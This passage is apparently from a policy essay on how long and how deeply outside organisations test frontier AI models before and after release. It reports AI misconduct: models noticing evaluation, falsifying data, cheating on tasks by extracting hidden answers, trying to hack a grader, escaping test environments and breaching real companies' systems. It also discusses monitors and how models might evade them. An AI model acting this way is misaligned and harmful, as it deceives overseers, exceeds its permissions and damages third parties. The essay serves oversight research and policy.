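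Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, received snapshots of the model on 24 and 26 January. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, meaning no flagrant sign of the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. But the model's outputs often mentioned that it was being evaluated. Apollo judged that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic wrote a summary stating that Apollo's testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

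The release came 12 days after Apollo received its first snapshot, and miclchen adds that Apollo has indicated its testing time was shorter. To have 20 business days before the release, Apollo would have needed access from about 8 January, 16 days earlier than it got it. Apollo did not say how long the new experiments would have taken, so even four weeks might have been too short to finish them, but a four-week minimum would at least have let Apollo start them.

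Declining to give an assessment is about the strongest protest an invited tester can make, and the release went ahead. METR (2026) notes in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report that the company also named external testing among the sources of its alignment assessment, which found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. The assessment drew on much else, including simulated scenarios, study of the model's internals and monitoring of pilot use, and Anthropic was open about the inconclusive result with Apollo. Even so, three days of work on one kind of sabotage and an inconclusive test are little outside evidence for so broad a claim.

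Opus 4.6 would have met a rule that required two outside organisations but no minimum time, because UK AISI, CAISI and Apollo all had access to it. The two requirements therefore depend on each other, since a developer can easily list a second tester in its system card if that tester needs only a weekend.

Seven months later Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rates as Critical in cybersecurity. Only two of those days included high-volume access to a snapshot whose reasoning Apollo could read. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the testing window was short and the model, at its highest reasoning setting, voiced awareness of being tested in about half of all samples.

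UK AISI also ran short of time on Astra. It studied how well people can monitor the model's reasoning but could not complete the agentic tests, in which the model works through long tasks with tools. The institute was therefore less sure how the model might evade monitors in practice. OpenAI launched Astra with monitoring as an extra layer of protection, so the unfinished tests concerned a safeguard it was about to use.

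### Ready-made tests

Charnock and colleagues expect testers who have three weeks or less to rely mostly on public benchmarks and familiar prompts. These methods find obvious weaknesses and give a rough idea of what a model can do, but a developer can run public benchmarks itself, often before the outside testers arrive. Outside testers add most by trying things the developer has not thought of, and that work takes the longest. More time also makes false alarms less likely, because testers can rerun a surprising result before they report it.

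METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how an existing test can go wrong. METR began with its standard set of software tasks. It uses these to estimate the task length, measured by the time a skilled person would need, at which a model fails half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had run with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

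METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated the cheating. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far beyond others of its time, partly because of benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR does not attribute these problems to a lack of time, but once a standard test no longer gives reliable results for a model, testers have to repair or replace it, and a short testing window rarely allows for that.

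There is evidence on the other side. UK AISI did have a new test for GPT-6 Astra, based on recent cases of models attacking open-source software. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. An institute with permanent staff can prepare such a test before its testing window opens, which small organisations may find harder. Ready-made tests can also reveal unexpected behaviour. Andon Labs ran Claude Opus 4.6 through an existing simulation of a vending-machine business, mainly to measure its abilities, and saw the model collude on prices and lie to customers about refunds.

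The three-week figure is Charnock and colleagues' judgement, based on published reports and discussions with experts. They did not compare similar teams that had different amounts of time. AEF-1, the testers' own voluntary standard, similarly states that tests of substantially novel systems often need at least 20 business days. This shows that some testers find the number reasonable, but the standard appeared five months after the European code and may have taken the number from it.

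The same authors list several drawbacks of a longer window. Developers must assign staff to supervise the test and may have to delay the release. The model may also change so much over 20 business days that the testers assess something different from what the public gets. The delay could be considerable, since four weeks is more than a third of the 73 days between Anthropic's releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Developers could reduce it by running outside tests alongside their own, and a short follow-up can deal with some changes to the model. UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final version.

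### Twelve weeks for financial firms

European financial law already sets a fixed minimum for a similar test. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), authorities select important financial firms for threat-led penetration testing. Specialists first study who might attack each firm and how. Testers then carry out realistic attacks on its live systems without most of its staff knowing about the test.

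The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which is in force, sets out the detailed rules. Under Article 11(5), the active attack phase must be proportionate in length to the scope of the test and to the scale and complexity of the firms involved, and must "in any case" last at least 12 weeks. The Commission reasoned that testers need enough time to go through every stage of an attack and reach their targets. It based the 12-week minimum on experience with TIBER-EU, an earlier European testing framework.

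The 12 weeks cover only the attack. Gathering intelligence beforehand typically takes about four weeks, and the testers have up to four weeks afterwards to write their report. Within ten weeks of the attack phase, the testers and the firm's defenders must replay what each side did, and the firm later submits a plan to fix the weaknesses. By comparison, the 20 business days in the AI code have to cover design, debugging, running and analysis.

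Financial regulators have other requirements besides the 12 weeks. The public authority in charge approves the scope of the test, the intelligence report and the attack plan, and it can reject unsuitable testers. An outside team normally needs a leader with at least five years' experience and at least two other members with two years each. If the testers can continue only by cooperating with the defenders for a while, that time still counts towards the 12 weeks under the Commission's rules.

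DORA gives less support to the requirement for two organisations. The intelligence provider must always be external, but the same company may supply both the intelligence and the testers if it keeps their staff separate. Firms may sometimes use their own employees as testers, but must use external ones every third test. The rules therefore separate intelligence from testing but do not require two teams to attack the same systems independently.

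The comparison with AI is also weaker because testing would delay an AI product but not a bank's. A bank stays open during its 12-week test, whereas a frontier developer would hold back a finished model. DORA testing also happens only about once every three years, according to *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*, while a leading AI developer may release several models in one year. These differences are good reasons for a shorter minimum in AI, and four weeks is a third of the financial minimum. Still, European regulators set a firm minimum for adversarial testing in the same year that the AI code offered only an example.

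### Whether the minimum would become the maximum

The most common worry about fixed minimums is that people treat them as targets. A developer that must allow 20 business days would plan its launch around exactly 20. A tester who asked for 30 would find it harder to get them, because the developer could reply that the regulator considers 20 enough. Companies that now give more time might cut back. These include xAI and perhaps Google DeepMind, if the figures they gave the Future of Life Institute are right.

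If developers treated the four-week minimum as a maximum, most testers whose windows have been published would still get more time, because most of those windows are well under four weeks. The longest tests would get shorter, though, and they may be the ones most likely to find something new. Suppose eight of ten testers now get one week and the other two get six, for a total of 20 weeks. If every developer allowed exactly four weeks, the total would double to 40, but the two longest tests would each lose two weeks.

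The objection is stronger when applied to the number of organisations. By the Future of Life Institute's count, nine outside groups tested GPT-5, although one was a team from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Five of the nine worked on biological risks. A minimum of two per model would not require OpenAI to do more and might give it an excuse to invite fewer. It would mainly affect developers that name no outside testers. Requiring two organisations for each serious risk would be more demanding, though some leading developers already meet that standard for some risks.

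The wording of the rule can also reduce the danger. Article 11(5) of the DORA rules requires the length of a test to be proportionate to its scope and at least 12 weeks, so a firm with complex systems cannot assume that 12 weeks is automatically enough. The attack phase ends only when the firm's control team, the intelligence provider, the testers and the authority's test managers agree that it should. A rule for AI could likewise require a period suited to the model, with a minimum of 20 business days, and give the testers a say in when the work is finished.

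Such wording does not prove that financial tests run longer than 12 weeks in practice. It also depends on a public official taking part in the decision to stop, which none of the AI rules in force provides for. Without that official, a tester that hopes to be invited back may well agree to finish on day 20, even if it wanted to try more.

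## The case for fitting the test to the model

A fixed minimum applies equally to a model that sets new records and to a cheaper version of last month's model. The Frontier Model Forum and several large developers would base the length of outside testing and the number of testers on the risk each model poses. They argue that minor updates need little new testing, that few organisations can do the work, that outside access creates security risks, and that delay is expensive. A carefully written rule could address many of these concerns. But their approach also requires someone to judge a model's risk before it has been tested, and deciding who should do that is harder.

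### Three purposes for outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum's technical report *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) describes how the Forum's members use outside assessors. It divides assessments by purpose into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor may rerun the developer's tests, review the whole argument from the results to the decision to release, or examine whether the tests measure the right thing. For example, an assessor might ask whether a set of hacking exercises measures real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles. Rerunning everything is expensive, so assessors more often repeat surprising results or those that fall just short of a danger threshold.

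In robustness work, outsiders use their own methods, including attempts to break the model's safeguards. This comes closest to external red-teaming. In supplementation, outsiders provide expertise or staff the developer lacks, such as biosecurity specialists who help design its internal tests.

The three kinds of work need different amounts of time and access. A review of test designs is most useful early, while the developer can still change them, and it depends more on documents than on access to a model. Four weeks with a finished model would come too late for that review. People who attack safeguards need a nearly final model, and the Forum accepts that manual attacks take substantial time. A minimum measured only in days of model access therefore suits robustness work best, and it might draw staff and money away from confirmation.

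Under its "where appropriate" standard, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, while a model near or past one might also benefit from robustness testing. This is a reasonable way to use scarce experts, but the Forum describes its members' current practices rather than prescribing standards, so it gives no minimum even for the most dangerous models. It also accepts open-ended assessment by a company's own staff if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that did the original tests, so a developer could follow this advice without letting any outsider attack its model.

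Timing is also a problem, because a developer has to judge a model's risk before deciding how much testing it needs, but learns about that risk through testing. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during outside cybersecurity tests in 2026. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not indicated misalignment this severe. A developer that used the same audit to decide how much outside testing to arrange could easily have arranged too little.

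A risk-based rule would work better if it depended on facts that outsiders can check in advance, such as training compute, benchmark scores, or whether the model will have new tools. These are crude signs of danger, but the developer has less room to interpret them in its own favour.

### Objections to the European drafts

Developers asked for similar flexibility while independent experts were drafting the European code. Microsoft sent comments on two of the drafts to the German government in February and April 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register.

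The code's second draft called for developers to give outside evaluators sufficient time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access on request. Microsoft objected in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* that this went far beyond current norms, under which developers give selected assessors access on strict conditions. It wanted the code to recognise other methods, such as external research and bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws). These methods can find problems that a short test misses, but Microsoft was describing their use after deployment, when they can no longer inform the decision to release.

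A group of model providers went further in a joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which Google's German subsidiary sent to the German government in February 2025, according to Lobbyregister. The group wanted outside assessment to be optional. Such assessment would be encouraged only if a developer lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself and also could not show that its model posed no more risk than models already on the European market. The providers also wanted to stop assessors from publishing their results, arguing that publication could discourage cooperation.

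Microsoft took much the same position in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, adding the condition that the developer can find qualified assessors. It also argued that a code requiring outside assessors would go beyond the AI Act, which is fair as a legal point.

The condition about expertise is harder to defend. It treats outside testing only as a way to fill gaps in a developer's knowledge and ignores the value of an independent check. A leading developer with a strong in-house team would rarely meet the condition, except perhaps where a test required classified information. The companies building the most powerful models would then have the least reason to invite outside testers, which is nearly the opposite of matching testing to risk.

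Others lobbied on both sides. An official of CCIA, a technology trade group, complained to Euronews (2025) about "burdensome external risk assessments" in the third draft of the code. The Future of Life Institute wanted the code to require testing by qualified and independent third parties, according to its Lobbyregister entry.

The final code requires outside evaluators but exempts both models similar to a safe one and developers that search for a qualified evaluator and find none. Those exemptions resemble two of the conditions Microsoft wanted. The code does not exempt developers that consider their own staff expert enough. Microsoft signed it despite its objections. Bitkom, a German industry association, welcomed the final text as simpler than the early drafts but still warned in *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025) of difficult risk assessments and heavy bureaucracy.

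### Minor updates

The argument about minor updates is easy to accept in clear cases. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 and two smaller versions, mini and nano, 12 days later. On a capabilities index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from more than 50 benchmarks, mini scores about seven points below GPT-5.4 and nano almost ten. If every version needed four weeks with two organisations, testers would spend as long on the two weaker models as on the two stronger ones.

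The joint position paper made a similar argument against an earlier proposal that developers rerun their evaluations every six months. The providers wanted new evaluations when a model had materially changed. The same principle could apply to a four-week minimum, and the final European code already follows it in its exemption for similar models.

It can be hard to decide which changes are minor. Charnock and colleagues point out that the software around a model can significantly affect its performance even when the model stays the same. An update that gives an old model new tools may therefore need more testing than one that slightly raises its benchmark scores.

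An outside organisation could check the developer's claim that a new model resembles an old one by rerunning a sample of the benchmarks, comparing the two models' safeguards and looking for new tools. In the Forum's terms, this would be a small confirmation exercise, and it might take days instead of weeks if the outsiders already had the tests. Only models that failed the comparison would need the full four weeks. This exemption would answer most of the objection without relying entirely on the developer's word.

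### The shortage of testers

The Frontier Model Forum and Microsoft both wrote in 2025 that few outside organisations could assess frontier models well. Testers need to understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity or cybersecurity, a combination the Forum calls rare. They must also be able to protect the secrets they see.

The severity of the shortage depends on what the rule requires. Suppose ten developers each release three frontier models a year, and two teams test each model for four weeks. That comes to 240 team-weeks a year, or six teams working 40 weeks each, which seems achievable. If the rule required two teams for each of the European code's four main risks, the same releases would need 24 teams. Few of those teams could fill in for one another, since a biology team, for example, cannot do a cybersecurity team's work.

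Releases also come in clusters. Epoch AI's list for April 2026 includes Meta's Muse Spark on the 8th, Claude Opus 4.7 on the 16th, a beta version of Grok 4.3 on the 17th, GPT-5.5 on the 23rd and DeepSeek's V4 Pro on the 24th. If each developer had allowed four weeks for testing before its release, all five testing windows would have overlapped from 27 March to 8 April. With two teams per model, ten teams would have been working at once, well above the yearly average of six in the example above. Some developers would have had to start testing earlier or release later, or the testers would have needed staff who were idle for part of the year.

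More money would help, and the Forum itself calls for accreditation, training programmes and lasting funding. A binding rule could make that funding easier to find. Testers now often get short notice, which makes it hard to hire specialists. If they knew that a certain number of models would need testing every year, they could hire in advance. Regulators could also phase the rule in, starting with one organisation and only the most capable models.

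Training specialists takes longer than raising money, though, and a sudden rise in demand could bring in weak testers who produce reassuring reports. Regulators would therefore need to decide who is qualified. Microsoft opposed detailed credentials for evaluators, arguing that nobody had yet developed standards for measuring their readiness. A doctorate may be a poor guide to skill at breaking safeguards. But without an agreed standard, it is hard to count the qualified testers and so to check the claim that there are too few.

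### Secrets and outside access

Developers worry most about giving outsiders deep access to their models. The joint position paper called the second draft's demands for grey-box and white-box access a "red line". The providers wanted to limit outside testers to an API, which lets them send requests to a model that stays on the company's own servers.

Charnock and colleagues agree that deep access has risks. A tester who can fine-tune a model or study its filters may learn how to bypass those filters, and the methods would help an attacker if they leaked. A malicious tester could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Testers who work for several developers may also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Using two testing organisations instead of one would usually give more people this knowledge.

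Companies in other industries limit these dangers by giving auditors temporary accounts that expire automatically, showing them only what their task requires, logging what they open, and making them read sensitive documents on site. Charnock and colleagues add that an API can support some grey-box and white-box tests without releasing the model's parameters, so providers can allow some deep testing through the method they prefer. Some newer tools for protecting secrets are less practical. For example, secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments, still require all parties to be online at the same time.

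Setting up these safeguards takes staff time, which a developer may be short of near a release. But a four-week minimum could apply to black-box testing alone, so this is mainly an objection to rules that also require deeper access.

### Tests that reached real companies

An outside test can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found six in which its models had entered the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

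The models had been working in or interacting with an environment run by the testing company Irregular. Their task was to break into fictional targets and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did have it, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models also ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse.

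The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional target, carried on after recognising that the systems were real, and accessed several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real. The earliest incidents dated from April, but nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed the incidents until the review in late July. OpenAI later disclosed a similar fault in an environment run by Irregular, so one tester's weak controls can affect several developers when they share the same few testers.

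A sealed environment would not have prevented every incident. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in one of its own tests, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic mentions this case in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. It announced on 31 August that external ones had resumed, so those were paused for at most 39 days. Reuters reported that the pause in external tests of unreleased models had lasted "several weeks". Under a strict four-week rule, a model that still needed an outside cybersecurity test could have waited more than a month before its four weeks began. A workable rule would therefore need to cover halted tests, perhaps by letting another organisation take over or letting a regulator approve a limited release.

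The incidents are a good reason to limit who may test a model without safeguards, but a weaker reason to prefer short tests. Anthropic blames poor checks of the internet connection and the lack of real-time monitoring, and does not suggest that the tests ran too long. Bringing the work in-house would not remove the risk. When Anthropic checked its internal tests, it found various configuration faults that its models had used, although none led to a breach of outside systems.

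Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow stricter practices. By default, they should use a hardened environment without internet access and check it before every evaluation. They should confirm that each challenge has a solution, because models often look for other routes when a task is impossible. The instructions should set explicit limits, and a monitor should end any run that breaks them. Before the evaluation, the model should also try to escape from the environment, under close human supervision and ideally at length.

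The tester can only do that last check after receiving the model, so it uses up part of the testing window. A tester with three days would have to choose between checking the environment properly and testing the model. For cybersecurity testing at least, the need for better security is a reason for a longer window.

### The price of delay

A developer that waits four weeks earns nothing from the new model during that time, and a rival may overtake it. Seventeen models took the lead on Epoch AI's index between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. A wait of 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, could take up roughly 57% of a lead that long.

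Some leads were even shorter. Gemini 3 Pro took first place on Epoch AI's scores on 18 November 2025 and lost it 23 days later, on 11 December. If Google alone had waited another 28 days to release it, the model would never have led. If the same rule had delayed both Google and the company that overtook it by 28 days, Gemini 3 Pro would still have led for 23 days.

The 57% figure probably overstates the commercial loss, because a model can go on making money after it loses first place. Epoch AI also counts any increase in score as a change of leader, even when the difference is smaller than the measurement uncertainty. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, lost first place to the company's GPT-5 Pro, which scored less than half a point higher. Three of the six longest leads since March 2023 ended when one OpenAI model replaced another.

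When outside tests overlap with the developer's own tests and launch preparations, the extra delay is only 28 days minus the time outside testers would have had anyway. The table shows this delay for three releases, counting from the day the tester first had access and assuming the developer could not have shared a usable version earlier.

| Release | First access before release | Extra delay under a 28-day minimum | Share of a 49-day lead |
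|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (METR) | 28 days | None | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 (SecureBio) | 21 days | 7 days | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Apollo Research) | 12 days | 16 days | 33% |
| A release with no earlier outside access | 0 days | 28 days | 57% |

These figures apply only if the early version is close enough to the final one for the results to hold. If the developer changes the model substantially in the last week, testers may need to redo some of their work, which would lengthen the delay. A rule that counted only days with the final version would delay release by the full 28 days, unless the developer finished the model early and did its remaining release work during the wait.

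Delaying a release harms users too, such as a security company that could use the new model to find weaknesses before attackers do. Users can also lose access to a model after its release. Anthropic suspended its latest models in 2026, the same month it opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations, which annoyed customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Longer testing might not have prevented that suspension, but a fair estimate of the harm from delay should also account for the interruptions that earlier testing could avoid.

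Anthropic's decisions suggest that a large developer can manage an interruption of about this length. In April 2026 it froze all changes to the environments in which it trains its production models for roughly a month to repair faults in them. It still released Claude Opus 4.7 that month and Opus 4.8 in late May. After the July incidents it paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Freezing one part of training is a smaller burden than holding back a finished product, and a smaller company might find either harder to manage. But for a large developer releasing a model much more capable than its predecessors, a few weeks' delay looks manageable, particularly if its rivals have to wait too.

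## The case for continuous evaluation inside the company

Some researchers and company leaders want outside evaluators to work inside the company throughout the year, because a testing window before release, however long, covers only part of a model's life. A developer's own staff use a new model before the public does, and the developer keeps changing it after launch. Rules about pre-release testing, strict or flexible, are based on the assumption that danger begins at release, which these critics think is too late.

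### Use before release

Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model for tasks such as writing code or running experiments, can begin before outsiders finish testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI deployed GPT-5 broadly inside the company before external safety tests ended. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its public release, one of the longest published testing periods, but even that ended too late to fully inform the decision to deploy the model internally.

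Developers can finish outside testing before they deploy a model widely inside the company. xAI and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute that they did this. If xAI's answers are accurate, it also gave a tester more than five weeks, so even a long test can come before internal use. A rule could therefore keep the four weeks and start them earlier. This would be harder to enforce, because product launches are public but few outsiders know when a company gives a model to its engineers.

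Internal use matters more as models do more of the research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. A model that helps train its successor could pass on a fault or sabotage the work before outside testers receive either model.

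Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of frontier developers in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never offers it to customers. Risk also depends on computing hardware and on how the company makes decisions, neither of which is covered by a test of the model alone.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust the model and the software around it, and users change what they do with it. A four-week test could be partly out of date by the time its report appears. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when a key condition fails.

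### The Hugging Face breach

During an internal evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that act through software tools) broke into Hugging Face. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the grader that scored them. A testing window tied to a public launch would have opened too late to prevent the break-in.

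This supports earlier outside scrutiny, but evaluators inside the company would also have had to notice the danger. Some evidence suggests they could have. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI for a pilot review, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. They found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Testers who only send prompts to a finished model could not have examined that system.

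The pair assessed the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July, so some of the weaknesses may have existed during the breach. This doesn't show that they contributed to it, and an evaluator who arrived in June might have examined something else. External evaluators can also miss problems in their own tests, as Irregular did when Anthropic's models entered real organisations' systems.

California has since sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleges the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Some of the incidents may have involved models already on sale. But if problems are anywhere near that frequent, a month of testing per model would catch only some of them.

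### The promise of embedded evaluators

Amodei proposes that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". These embedded evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, and help assess models' alignment during training and in the finished product. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike those supervisors, who have a regulator's authority, embedded evaluators currently rely on the company's consent.

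Amodei accepts that even a long report by a company on itself is limited. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but he writes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", as quoted in Ball's (2026) *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Embedded evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A tester who receives only a finished model cannot tell whether the company followed its own rules while training it.

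The essay appeared on 12 September. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for its rivals and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the commitment "a great idea" and added "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, six days later. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) gives the lead role to Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The deal is not exclusive, and Anthropic promised to announce other evaluators within weeks, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.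 Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own money, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table lists them alongside Accenture's Faculty and the summer pilot.

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Published terms |
|---|---|---|---|
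| METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI | Monitoring of internal agents | One researcher each, 21 July to 11 August |
| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic | Red-teaming, alignment and safeguards | Access comparable to an employee's; Anthropic pays |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models undermine their own or their successors' alignment and controls | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
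| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with publication of findings |

The summer pilot involved two people and lasted 16 working days, less than the proposed four-week minimum. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a longer project of six weeks. These programmes might become continuous, but OpenAI has so far set them up for fixed periods.

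Apollo's project is much larger. If all six people work full time for four months, they will work about 500 days in total. In September, Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Embedded evaluators also study different questions. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their controls, whether tests can elicit this behaviour, whether it occurs during internal deployment, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. A team with a finished model could test its behaviour and, with access to its reasoning, look for signs of subversion there. But the team would need the company's records to learn what training encouraged or what the model did inside the company. ITPro reports that OpenAI will give Apollo training data, flagged behaviour and records of past interventions.

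### What an audit can conclude

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify. Their four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, run from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification in which a company could not easily deceive its auditors.

AAL-1 matches current best practice. At this level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. For example, an auditor might conclude that one version of a model, set up as the company described, gave no useful help with a set of biological tasks.

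At AAL-2 the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's word and assesses risks across the company. This might let the auditor judge whether staff follow the company's rules on internal deployment. At AAL-3 the auditor makes fewer assumptions and has a fuller view of the company's systems and processes. Only AAL-4 lets an auditor rule out significant deception, such as a company showing its auditors one model while secretly running another.

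Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 unachievable for now, for technical and organisational reasons.

A four-week test by two organisations would probably stay near AAL-1. The extra days would make its conclusions about the model more reliable, but both organisations would still depend on the company to tell them what they were testing and how its staff used it. OpenAI's new assessors can receive source code, training data and explanations from researchers, which is closer to the access required for AAL-2. But each has a fairly narrow task, so no single assessor will assess risks across the company.

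The scale also casts doubt on Amodei's claim that embedded evaluators are the key to verifying companies' promises. These evaluators can catch careless breaches and contradictions between policy and practice. But a company determined to mislead them could still hide a project or withhold records, and no method yet exists to rule this out.

### Access without evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make evaluators' results useful now that companies have promised them access. An evaluator working inside a company still needs a precise question and a test that could produce an unwelcome result. If an evaluator spends a year there and finds nothing, the company may be safe, or the evaluator may have looked in the wrong places. This is the false-negative problem again, and it is harder for outsiders to judge because the work has no fixed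 list of tests.

The public may also see very little of what the evaluators learn. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the summer pilot, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information and that the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI later told the evaluators that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. METR and Redwood expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

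Apollo's agreement improves on this in one respect, since it lets Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. That right matters because outsiders can easily overestimate how thorough an evaluation with long access was. A team could spend much of four months inside a company waiting for permission to see the data it needs. SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra is easier to judge. NPR found in SecureBio's disclosure that OpenAI agreed to five business days and SecureBio received four, so the test was clearly short.

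### Growing close to the company

Evaluators who work beside a company's staff may start to see its decisions as the staff do. They hear the staff's reasons for taking shortcuts, make friends and perhaps hope for a job. Visiting testers also have a reason to please the company, because they want to be invited back, but they have less time to form such ties. OpenAI says its rules for assessors include conflict-of-interest disclosure and cool-off periods. Companies could also replace embedded evaluators regularly, though each replacement would lose some of the familiarity that makes embedding useful.

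Anthropic's first evaluation partner, Accenture, was already a commercial partner. Anthropic (2025) had announced a large expansion of that partnership, including Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff and a business group built around the model. An Accenture evaluator who finds a serious fault will be criticising a product that colleagues help clients to use. NPR reports that the companies' announcements of the evaluation deal did not address this potential conflict. In a letter published on the same day as the deal, the AI Evaluator Forum says evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they evaluate.

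Anthropic also pays Accenture directly. It says it does this because the work is urgent, and it thinks the funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times. Until then, Accenture has two financial reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

OpenAI limits contact between its assessors and its staff, which may keep the two groups from growing too close but also makes the assessors less useful. Only employees OpenAI has approved in advance can talk freely with Apollo's team. If anyone else contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR, whose story the station carried, that employees help evaluators find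 their blind spots. An engineer who wants to mention a problem quietly will probably hesitate if the company has to know first.

### Promises that can shrink

Companies offer this access voluntarily and can reduce it without breaking any law. In September, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-like access. By mid-November, Von Arx was objecting that OpenAI's assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

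Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, takes a position between these two. He welcomes the programme, especially since OpenAI invited the partners voluntarily, and considers them credible. But he concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning that stronger pledge, and he hopes the pilots will be a step towards meeting it. That seems fair, since companies often begin with a limited trial, and four months inside OpenAI is far more than Apollo had before.

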